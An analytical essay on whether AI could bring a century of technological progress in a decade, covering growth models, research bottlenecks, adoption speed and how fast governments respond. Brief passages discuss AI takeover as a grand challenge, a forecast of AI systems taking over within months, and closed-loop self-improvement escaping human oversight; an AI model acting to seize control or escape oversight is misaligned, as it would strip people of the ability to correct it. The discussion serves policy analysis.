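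Both values come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The effective number of researchers has grown about twentyfold since 1930, while technology has advanced at a roughly constant rate. If nobody duplicated anyone's work, λ would be 1 and this record would imply a β of 3.1. Bloom and colleagues instead assume λ is 0.75, so duplication explains part of the decline in what each researcher achieves, and β falls to 2.4.

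The value of λ is mostly an assumption, because duplicated research and ideas getting harder to find look much the same in the historical data. Other economists have found some evidence that λ is above 0.5. It could also be closer to 1 for AI, because the growth of research may have drawn in less able people. That would look like duplication in the data but wouldn't happen with copies of the same model.

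Productivity growth stays steady only when rising research effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The growth rate is then λ times the growth in effort, divided by β. If research effort grows 4% a year, productivity grows 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. After a century at that rate, the economy is about three and a half times as productive. Achieving the same gain in a decade requires growth of about 12.5% a year.

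Making progress ten times as fast straight away takes 21.5 times as much research effort, since 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is ten. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort also has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, or about 29-fold over the decade. Together, these require a roughly 620-fold increase in effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if effort rises smoothly, with no jump at the start, it has to double about once a year, which makes a thousandfold increase over ten years.

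In the conservative case, research effort grows ten-million-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that technology would then reach about 50 times its starting level, the equivalent of more than 300 years of progress. (Solving the equation from a starting growth rate of 1.25% gives about 280 years.) That is about ten thousand times more effort than a century of progress needs, but it produces only about three centuries of progress. Because of these diminishing returns, the result doesn't depend much on the exact estimate of effort. If effort doubled only half as many times, it would grow about 3,000-fold, and the decade would still bring about a century of progress.

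### Waiting for experiments

So far the model has included only the thinking part of research. Research also needs laboratories, pilot plants and people to run them. Some experiments can't begin until others have finished, and a drug trial has to last long enough to show what happens to the patients. If these don't speed up along with the thinking, each extra AI researcher will add less than the one before.

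MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by splitting research effort into thinking, weighted 0.7, and physical work and equipment, weighted 0.3. They chose 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of American R&D spending. If the physical part doesn't grow, a tenfold speed-up requires an immediate 80-fold increase in thinking, followed by growth of about 57% a year. That comes to roughly 7,000 times as much thinking over the decade, and they allow for 10,000. The conservative case still has a thousand times more than that, for which the equation gives about 170 years of progress.

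The result depends heavily on the 0.7, which is the share of spending that goes on people. Many of those people handle samples or build equipment, which software can't do by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that thinking and human labour differ, but suggest that AI could also take over some of the work that counts as non-labour spending today. If the weight on thinking is 0.5, the conservative case brings only about a century of progress, and if it is 0.3, less than fifty years. But it is pessimistic to assume that nobody builds an extra laboratory in ten years when the rewards would be huge.

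A footnote in the same paper raises a bigger problem, which it credits to the economist Phil Trammell. A growing population of AI researchers would presumably start with the work that is easiest to divide. The remaining work would get harder and harder to divide, until an additional researcher could do little except wait for results. The pace of progress might then rise only with the logarithm of effort, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the pace instead of multiplying it, as in the main model.

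The table compares the two rules, leaving out fishing out. Both respond in the same way to a small increase in today's effort.

| Increase in research effort | Pace of progress in the main model | Pace of progress with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 32 times | 4.5 times |
| 1,000 times | 178 times | 6.2 times |
| 10 million times | about 178,000 times | 13 times |

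The conservative case's ten-million-fold increase therefore gives a thirteenfold speed-up. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that this is still above the tenfold speed-up needed for a century of progress in a decade, but close enough that the case no longer seems clear, especially once ideas also get harder to find.

The case for a century in a decade is somewhat weaker than that, because progress reaches thirteen times its old pace only at the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily from parity, the pace averages about seven times the old one, which gives 70 years of progress in ten. Adding fishing out at the same strength as before lowers the total to just under 40 years. Even the aggressive case, with a hundred trillion times as much effort, gives only about 53 years. Fitting four or five decades of progress into one would still be a serious problem for a legislature, but it isn't a century,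 and more chips would do little to change that.

History can't really show which rule is right, because it covers a twentyfold increase in researchers and the two rules give very different results only at much larger increases. Choosing between them requires judging how much research could go ahead without waiting for anything, which varies a lot by field.

### Ways around the bottleneck

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow progress, but they doubt that this would be enough to prevent a century of technological progress in a decade. One reason they give is that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't limit the rest. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, the world could still see a century's worth overall if mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and fields that rely on simulation advanced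 far enough.

They also expect abundant thinking to get more out of scarce experiments. It would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. Researchers could reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. There would also be a strong incentive to run more experiments, first by moving people into laboratory work, perhaps managed by AI scientists, and later by using robots.

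Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is their best example. They estimate that laboratory methods, at their current rate, would have needed about 80 years to match what AlphaFold produced in one. They also point out that AlphaFold mainly predicts finished shapes, while laboratory work can show other details that matter for drugs. DeepMind could train AlphaFold only because biologists had spent decades working out protein structures in the laboratory. Fields without such data would have to collect it first.

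Finally, AI researchers would have advantages that an equal number of people wouldn't. They could train for the equivalent of a million years in a branch of mathematics that is only five years old, or know many sciences well enough to carry ideas between them. This is a good reason to think that counting AI researchers as people understates what they could do. It is a weaker answer to Trammell's point, because even a brilliant researcher can't speed up a result that takes six months, though they may need fewer results.

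MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technology in a decade is more likely than not, unless the world agrees to slow down. That decade would begin soon after parity, though turning the extra research into technology might delay it by a few years.

### A "compressed 21st century"

Research is harder to speed up in biology than in mathematics or computer science, because experiments have to wait for cells to grow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, nevertheless predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He called this the "compressed 21st century".

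Amodei reached a compression factor similar to MacAskill and Moorhouse's without using a growth model. He asked what more intelligence would add in a given field and what would hold it back. Research can have plenty of intelligence but too little of something else, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five limits: processes in the outside world take time, data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits restrict what people can do, and the laws of physics can't be changed. He expects these limits to slow research a lot at first and less later, as AI finds ways around some of them, for example by replacing experiments on animals with experiments on cells.

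His optimism about biology comes from the history of its biggest discoveries. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing method, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could work on many at once.

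The CRISPR example is a good one, but hindsight makes it easier to see which old observation was worth following up. In 1990 that observation was one of a very large number, and finding out which were useful would have taken laboratory work as well as insight. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks a hundredfold speed-up is unlikely because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them, and some discoveries have to wait for others.

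He is not very worried about clinical trials. He argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect a small benefit. Treatments with large effects get through faster. For example, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. If AI produced much better drugs, he thinks about a year from start to finish would be realistic.

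That is plausible for an infection that many people are catching, where a trial quickly shows who falls ill. It is much less plausible for a drug meant to prevent dementia thirty years later. Amodei says that progress on ageing would need better ways of predicting long-term effects, and that if AI doubled the human lifespan within the decade, people might not know it yet. He runs a company that sells AI, though he has worked as a biologist and neuroscientist and describes his forecasts as guesses.

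### Mathematics moves first

Since Amodei wrote, mathematics has become the clearest case of a field speeding up. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, from about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Complete computer-checkable proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and fourteen others needed repairs, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics.

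The work was also cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 on average. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

Six weeks later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Almost nobody had expected this so soon. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The hypothesis is one of the Millennium problems, a short list of especially prestigious problems in mathematics. A group of forecasters with strong track records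 had estimated a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

Mathematics has almost none of the bottlenecks on Amodei's list. It needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a finished proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs by the next day. Researchers can't test a proposed cancer drug that quickly, however well it is designed.

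How far these results carry over to other fields is uncertain. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Williams thinks that may be right, but also takes seriously the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Biology has definite tests, but they take weeks or years, which limits how many attempts an AI can learn from.

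Biologists' current use of AI fits this picture. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, biologists report using language models almost as much as specialised tools like AlphaFold. They use the language models for tasks such as reviewing literature, writing and coding, which surely saves time but leaves the experiments to people. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts a similar split across the sciences, with physical research and development probably advancing proportionally less than digital work by the end of the decade. It adds that the gap would create strong incentives to speed up the physical side.

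Even in mathematics, the number of problems solved is a crude measure of how many years of progress have been made. Mathematicians value a proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely for the new ideas it might contain, and in late November they were still trying to find out what those ideas were.

### What an average leaves out

Treating overall progress as an average is a problem when fields speed up by different amounts. If one of ten equally important fields sped up a hundredfold and the other nine carried on as before, the average pace would be about eleven times the old one. By that measure, the world would get more than a century of progress in a decade, even though nine of the ten fields had advanced only a decade.

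The average also fits the growth model poorly. MacAskill and Moorhouse define "technological progress" broadly, to include scientific and intellectual advances, so a century of new theorems would count. But the *A* in their equation is the productivity of the whole economy, and Bloom and colleagues estimated β from economic data. A theorem raises *A* only if it eventually helps someone produce something. If mathematics and computer science advanced by a century in a decade while everything else progressed at its ordinary pace, that might meet the broad definition but fall far short of the economic one.

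Fields that advance quickly can also shrink as a share of the economy, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges. American farming became enormously more productive over the twentieth century, but people's demand for food didn't grow nearly as much. Farming employed a large part of the workforce in 1900 and now accounts for less than one per cent of national output. If AI made software and mathematics almost free, spending would probably shift towards things that were still slow and expensive, such as construction and care, and the economy's average growth would depend increasingly on those.

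A separate compression factor for each field is more useful than a single one for technology as a whole when judging whether institutions can keep up. A medicines regulator that takes five years to respond would be little affected by a hundredfold speed-up in number theory. If drug discovery doubles its pace, ten years' worth of new drugs will arrive in the five years the regulator needs to correct one mistake. An agency that oversees software might face fifty or a hundred years' worth of new software in the same period. Some of the grand challenges arise in fields that would speed up greatly, and others in fields that would speed up less. Digital beings that might deserve rights, and surveillance systems that could keep an autocrat in power, depend heavily on software, whereas a race for resources in space needs rockets, which someone has to build and test.

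## Which decisions would arrive faster, and which would wait for adoption

Premise 3 is that if technology arrives ten times as fast, it will bring consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. That follows easily if people adopt inventions as quickly as researchers produce them. But if hospitals, firms and public agencies still take decades to adopt each one, many of the decisions will come later too, and institutions will have more time than the argument implies.

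In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that people who expect superintelligence tend to make together. The first is that AI will soon do most AI research, and the second is that superintelligence will quickly follow. The third is that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to do so. A person could accept the first two and reject the third.

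### The case for slow diffusion

The best-known case against the third claim is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, because a technology has to get through several stages before it changes much.

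The first stage is invention, when researchers develop a new method. The second is product development, which Narayanan and Kapoor call innovation, when companies turn the method into something people can use. Adoption is the decision by a person or firm to use the product. Diffusion is the wider process in which organisations, laws and habits change around the technology until it is part of ordinary life. Narayanan uses AI for coding as an example in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Large language models were the invention, and an AI code editor is a product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and a later stage might be software tailored to each person.

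Each stage between building a capable model and putting it to wide use has its own delays. A model can do well on tests and still make a poor product. A firm that buys the product has to reorganise its work, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Where mistakes could hurt people, safety rules and liability law add more delay. Electricity is the standard precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors, and the large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around the new source of power. Better motors alone would not have helped much. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

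*AI as Normal Technology* also points out that many people can use a tool without using it much. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, quotes these figures while disputing the essay. Both numbers have surely risen since the essay came out in April 2025, though the gap between trying a tool and relying on it is probably still large.

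The argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, because their thesis was never about how good the next model would be. For the same reason, AI's recent successes in mathematics don't refute it. The essay does reject a fast takeoff, and it calls superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. But someone who disagreed on both points could still think that organisations would take a long time to use what AI invented.

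The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on nearly everything. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of their theses, starting with the claim that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse. The group takes them to be claiming that safety worries will keep people from using AI for a very long time, maybe decades. But safety is only one of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor list, so evidence that people are happy to take risks with AI would weaken their case but not refute it.

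A fixed delay in adoption would give people warning of a rush of new technology but wouldn't make the rush any smaller. Suppose that every invention takes exactly 20 years to reach ordinary use, and that research speeds up tenfold in 2030. Legislatures would notice nothing unusual until 2050. After that, they would face ten years' worth of new technology every year, as predicted in premise 3. The rush would be smaller only if there were a limit on how much change organisations could absorb at once.

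Narayanan and Kapoor's line about the speed of institutional change suggests a limit on how fast organisations can adopt new systems, which is plausible for existing ones. A hospital can't retrain its nurses on ten new systems in the same year. The limit is weaker where new firms can build everything around AI from the start, because they have no old habits to change. Some existing firms would then lose their customers to these new firms without having adopted any of the new systems themselves.

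### Much more code, a little more software

Programmers have taken up AI quickly. Coding agents, which can carry out a whole programming task from a description, became common in the first half of 2025. *Agentic Much* (2026), a study of 128,018 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that between 22% and 29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Unlike firms, many of these projects have no managers, lawyers or regulators to satisfy, so adoption elsewhere is probably slower.

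AI tools have had a much smaller effect on finished software than on coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026, comparing developers who took up an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table gives the estimated combined effect of all three about half a year after developers adopted them.

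| What a developer produces | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for others to review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects contributed to | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Commits, the usual measure of coding activity, rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. The lines-of-code figure exaggerates the gain because AI agents tend to write longer code than people do, but that can't explain why the effect keeps shrinking further down the table.

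Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing changes or deciding what to release. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one can replace the other. At zero, more code is useless without more human effort, while at one or above, enough extra code can always make up for a shortage of people. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which makes code a poor replacement for human effort.

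Demirer and colleagues fitted their model to autocomplete, the simplest case, because it helps only with writing code. In the fitted model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9% or 10% if people handled all the later stages as before. Releases by autocomplete users rose by 10%, so this early tool had already delivered nearly all the gain possible from faster code writing alone. Agents achieved more because they also do some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI takes over more of those stages.

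The study is weaker evidence for decades of delay than it first appears, because the bottleneck it measured was already changing. Among early users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the gains in commits rose sharply when a stronger model came out in late 2025, and AI has improved a good deal since then.

Even if developers released far more software, people would still have to use it. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together got no more use in their first three months than before, and the same was true of Android apps and Chrome extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need longer to find the good ones, and these data aren't enough to tell which. The data also exclude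 software that firms write for their own use, which may provide much of the benefit.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, also suggests a small effect on output. It estimates that AI writes 29% of functions (small units of code) in the programming language Python in the United States, and that this has raised quarterly output by 3.6%. The 3.6% isn't directly comparable with the 180%, which describes the developers who adopted the tools.

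In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) interpret these results as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which someone decides what to build, someone builds it, and someone checks the result and answers for it. AI has shrunk the middle layer and left the other two mostly unchanged. They cite earlier research in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study, so developers often had a lot of other work even before AI.

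Narayanan and Kapoor don't think better models will remove the outer layers. They argue that people can choose to keep humans accountable, through law and shared norms, even if AI becomes reliable enough to work without them. They may well be right, but slow diffusion would then depend partly on policy. A country could relax its liability rules for fear of falling behind a rival, or a firm could stop checking its AI's work because its competitors had, so the delay would be shortest where competition was strongest.

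### Sorting the grand challenges

Forethought's list of grand challenges has ten headings. Job loss, the subject on which Narayanan and Kapoor have the most evidence, isn't one of them. The table sorts the ten by whether a challenge needs wide adoption or a few actors could bring it about. The sorting is a judgment, and several challenges could fit in either group.

| Grand challenge | What it concerns | Does it need wide adoption? |
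|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned AI overpowers humanity | No, one developer's system might be enough |
| Highly destructive technologies | Bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology | No, though someone has to build the weapons |
| Power-concentrating mechanisms | A small group uses AI to take or keep control | No |
| Value lock-in mechanisms | One set of values becomes very hard to change | No, if a few people already hold enough power |
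| AI agents and digital minds | The rights and legal standing of AI systems | Partly, since one company could create digital beings but most legal disputes would follow wide use |
| Space governance | Claims to resources beyond Earth | No, few states and firms can get there |
| New competitive pressures | Rivals push each other into choices that none of them wants | Partly, since an arms race needs only two sides but a market needs many |
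| Epistemic disruption | AI improves or distorts a society's ability to work out what is true | Mostly yes |
| Abundance | How to use and share enormous wealth | Yes |
| Unknown unknowns | Developments that nobody has foreseen | Nobody can say |

Half of the challenges, including those that would be hardest to undo, could come from a few actors. They might not come quickly, since a race for resources in space still needs rockets. But a state that could build rockets wouldn't have to wait for hospitals or offices to adopt AI.

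### Layoffs and seizures of power

Suppose an AI system becomes able to do most of the work of an insurance company's claims department. The company still has to buy a product, connect it to its records, satisfy its regulator and settle who is liable when a claim is wrongly refused. Firing people is also expensive, and the company loses knowledge that the remaining staff need to use the AI well. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most firms will do better to hire more slowly and let people leave when they choose. Thousands of insurers would adopt AI at different speeds, so a legislature could watch the first ones, try a retraining scheme and correct it before most workers were affected.

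The early figures mostly fit that picture. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that give notice of mass layoffs to say whether AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none said it was. By late May 2026, one company had, Nespresso. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if the filings are accurate, AI was a cause in the layoffs of 46 of about 25,000 workers. The true number could be higher, because companies might prefer not to tell the state that they had replaced people with software. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of American software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

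One survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite fits their argument less well. Of more than 1,000 executives, only 2% had made large job cuts because of AI already in use, while 21% had made them in anticipation of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that executives have fallen for a misleading story. They may be right, but the workers have lost their jobs either way. Expectations can spread through an economy much faster than technology does, and a government might have to deal with layoffs that the technology doesn't yet justify.

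A seizure of power would not have to wait for businesses across the economy to adopt AI. Someone who wants to take over a country illegally normally needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems could do enough of these people's work and obeyed one person or a small group, far fewer people would have to agree.

A system's developer could also use it before the public knew it existed, without first turning it into a product or waiting for customers to change their habits. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable systems for themselves, which would make such a head start more likely.

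One of the main disagreements between the two camps is how far anyone could get this way. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing their views, observes that superintelligence in *AI 2027* develops in relative isolation inside a research lab. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, progress comes from repeated feedback between research and real-world use, so a lab that kept its systems to itself would soon fall behind. The acceleration at Anthropic gives some support to each side. The company sped up its research by using its own models internally, which requires no outside adoption. But it also funds that research partly by selling AI to outsiders, and it learns from how they use it.

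According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted in November 2026 that AI was on course for very rapid progress and that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. His date may be far too early, and a prediction isn't evidence that a takeover would succeed, but his forecast doesn't depend on how quickly law firms and hospitals adopt AI.

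Slow diffusion could still offer some protection here. An army has to adopt AI before it can do without soldiers, and until then the soldiers can refuse orders. A company with a very capable model still has no police force. As armies, power grids and government offices come to depend more on AI, a small group or a misaligned system could take control of more of them. The speed of adoption therefore matters in both examples, but the second depends on adoption by a few powerful organisations, which a ruler may be able to order.

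### Whether the debate is about the right thing

In November 2026, Smith complained that almost every discussion of AI safety he came across was about whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether companies should slow down to keep it from causing an intelligence explosion. He connects the idea with I. J. Good and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in whose stories AI usually becomes godlike almost as soon as it passes a threshold.

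The challenges that a few actors could create give one reason to agree with him that this is the wrong debate. If an AI system can help a small group make a terrible weapon, it is just as dangerous after fifteen years of steady progress as after one year of explosive progress. A government that prepared only for an explosion, and relaxed when none came, could be badly unprepared for such a system.

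Faster research would make more of these problems arrive together, so a government could learn less from one before it had to deal with the next. The pace of research matters less for challenges that depend on wide adoption, because much of the delay comes after the invention.

### Resilience as the answer to misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect jobs slowly because adoption takes time, but they don't claim that slow adoption will stop a small group from misusing it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they note that many people accept their view of the economy but not their view of safety, which rests on a different argument. Their answer to misuse is resilience, meaning many separate defences across society, so that the failure of one doesn't lead to disaster.

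They reject the alternative, nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. They call it brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone steals one capable model, or a second country trains its own, the protection is gone. They warn that governments that fail to invest heavily in resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that drastic restrictions would do real harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

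Their case against nonproliferation is especially strong for seizures of power, because keeping the strongest AI in a few hands gives those few people a large advantage over everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect much faster change, make a compatible recommendation. They want data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain to be spread across democratic countries, and many parties to have access to the most advanced AI. But such broad access could make some kinds of weapon easier to build, so the best policy for one grand challenge may be a poor one for another.

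The main problem with resilience is that defences have to spread too. A fix for a software flaw protects a hospital only after the hospital has installed it. Thousands of hospitals would have to do so, with the same tight budgets and old habits that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow adoption elsewhere, while an attacker needs only one working system. If they are right about how slowly organisations change, governments have to start on defence well before the threat appears.

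They could reply that many of the defences are old. Hospitals can keep backups, governments can stockpile vaccines, and constitutions already divide control of the army and the courts. These measures also help against attacks that don't involve AI, so nobody has to predict the date of an intelligence explosion to justify them. This is a strong practical argument, though it is weaker for defences against weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

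In September 2026, Narayanan also accepted that his account might not hold under "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI improves AI without human involvement. He thinks it is good that people remain a bottleneck, because this keeps them in control as long as someone can oversee the AI at enough points in the process. With a closed loop, they could lose that control. He suggested that regulating the closed loop is more important and more practical than limiting computing power, and he welcomed a statement from OpenAI that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they can do it safely.

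One of the best-known sceptics of fast change favours regulating the process that the most worried researchers fear. Such a rule would apply to only a handful of companies, and regulators could adopt it before AI spreads through the economy. But to enforce it, they would need to know how much human oversight remained inside each company, and outsiders currently get most of that information from the companies themselves.

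## How quickly institutions notice and correct mistakes

A legislature or an agency would have to approve a rule against closed-loop research, and premise 4 is that such institutions can't speed up nearly as much as technology. Their speed has varied widely. In March 2020, the United States passed a relief law worth about two trillion dollars 16 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The European Union will have taken more than six and a half years to put its main rules for high-risk AI into effect.

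### What stays at the old pace

Forethought imagines the events of the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would be over in 31 hours, and Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. The real crisis lasted thirteen days, which gave President Kennedy time to reconsider. When he learned of the missiles on October 16, 1962, most of his advisers leaned towards bombing them. Nobody in the White House knew then that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear warheads. By the time Kennedy addressed the country on October 22, he had chosen a naval blockade, which left the Soviet Union room to back down. At ten times the speed, the shift from bombing to a blockade would have to happen within about 15 hours.

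Faster technological progress wouldn't necessarily shorten a crisis, though, because ships would still have to cross the Atlantic and leaders would still have to read each other's letters. MacAskill and Moorhouse's other version, in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, is more useful here because it shortens only the time people have to think. Elections raise the same problem, since at a compression factor of ten, a four-year term contains forty years of new technology, and voters can remove whoever handled it badly only at the end.

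Notice periods can also cause delay. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. Pfizer and BioNTech reported the first results of their final Covid-19 vaccine trial on November 9, 2020. An FDA advisory committee considered the vaccine on December 10, eight days after Britain had authorised it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the notice rule may partly explain the month between the results and the meeting. But the FDA also spent those weeks checking the data, so the rule itself may have added very little delay.

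The short waking day probably exaggerates the problem for some institutions. A government has many people working on different things at once and can hire more, so if ten times as many drug applications arrive, ten times as many reviewers can read them. It is much harder to divide the attention of a president or a supreme court, or to speed up a decision that has to wait for another one. Automated researchers face the same limit, since they can split up only some of their work.

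### The EU AI Act at ten times the pace

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on April 21, 2021, and the law entered into force on August 1, 2024, a little over 39 months later. If technology had advanced ten times as fast, that period would have contained about 33 years of change at the normal pace. This would be like drafting the law in 1991, when very few people had heard of the web, and bringing it into force in 2024.

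Even at the ordinary pace of AI progress, the technology changed while legislators were working on the EU's AI Act. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the European Commission proposed the law. The Commission's draft mostly sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as hiring or policing, which works badly for a model that people can use for almost anything. So negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models late in the process.

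Correcting a mistake through law also takes time after the law enters into force, because people still have to carry out the change and watch the results. The AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems were due to start applying on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply with them were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives both delays as reasons for moving the dates. Obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, and those for systems built into products such as lifts and toys start on August 2, 2028.

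The time from the proposal to the first of these obligations is six years and seven months. If technology advanced ten times faster, that period would contain about 66 years of progress. The full response time will be longer still, because nobody can observe how the obligations work in practice until they apply.

Amending the law went much faster. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is dated November 19, 2025, and the amendments took effect about eight months later, on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That was six days before the original deadline. EU laws normally enter into force twenty days after publication, but legislators shortened the wait to three days. They also used the amendments to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without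 their consent, a problem that had grown since they adopted the original law.

The Council's announcement, in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (the EEAS is the EU's diplomatic service), quotes a Cypriot minister who saw the adoption as proof that Europe can act with "unity, ambition and speed". The EU did act quickly, but the most important thing it did was give itself more time. That may well have been sensible, because companies would have struggled to follow rules that nobody had yet explained in detail.

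### Acting within weeks

Governments can move much faster than this in an emergency. The table compares several responses, including two from 2026. The last column shows how much technological change would happen during each one at a compression factor of ten.

| Response | Start and end | Time taken | Change at a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order restricting two Anthropic models | Release on June 9 to order on June 12, 2026 | 3 days | 1 month |
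| US Covid-19 relief law | Declaration of a pandemic on March 11 to signing on March 27, 2020 | 16 days | 5 months |
| US bank rescue law | Failure of Lehman Brothers on September 15 to signing on October 3, 2008 | 18 days | 6 months |
| Amendment of the EU AI Act | Proposal on November 19, 2025 to entry into force on July 27, 2026 | 8 months | 7 years |
| First US authorisation of a Covid-19 vaccine | Publication of the virus's genome on January 11 to authorisation on December 11, 2020 | 11 months | 9 years |
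| EU AI Act | Proposal on April 21, 2021 to entry into force on August 1, 2024 | 39 months | 33 years |
| US agencies' move to new cryptography | Executive order in June 2026 to the 2035 deadline | About 9 years | About 90 years |

A government can correct itself quickly, as the United States did during the 2008 bank rescue. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets. His three-page draft would have barred courts from reviewing his decisions. Congressional leaders turned it into a much longer bill with an oversight panel and a special inspector general. The House of Representatives voted that bill down on September 29, then passed a revised version on October 3. Within two weeks, the Treasury changed course and announced that it would use much of the money to buy shares in banks. The law gave it enough discretion to do this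 without going back to Congress.

These responses also built on earlier work. Treasury officials had written "Break the Glass", a plan for a banking collapse, in April 2008. Scientists had been working on mRNA vaccines for decades before the pandemic, and the relief law could send money through existing tax and unemployment systems. Almost everyone in power also agreed that there was an emergency, and the Senate passed the relief law 96 to 0.

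A deadly engineered virus might produce similar agreement, and governments could use some of the same tools against it. An emergency can also bring quick agreement on sending people money, because most legislators already know what that involves. But a 96–0 vote on whether digital beings deserve rights is hard to imagine, and dividing up resources in space would require institutions that don't yet exist.

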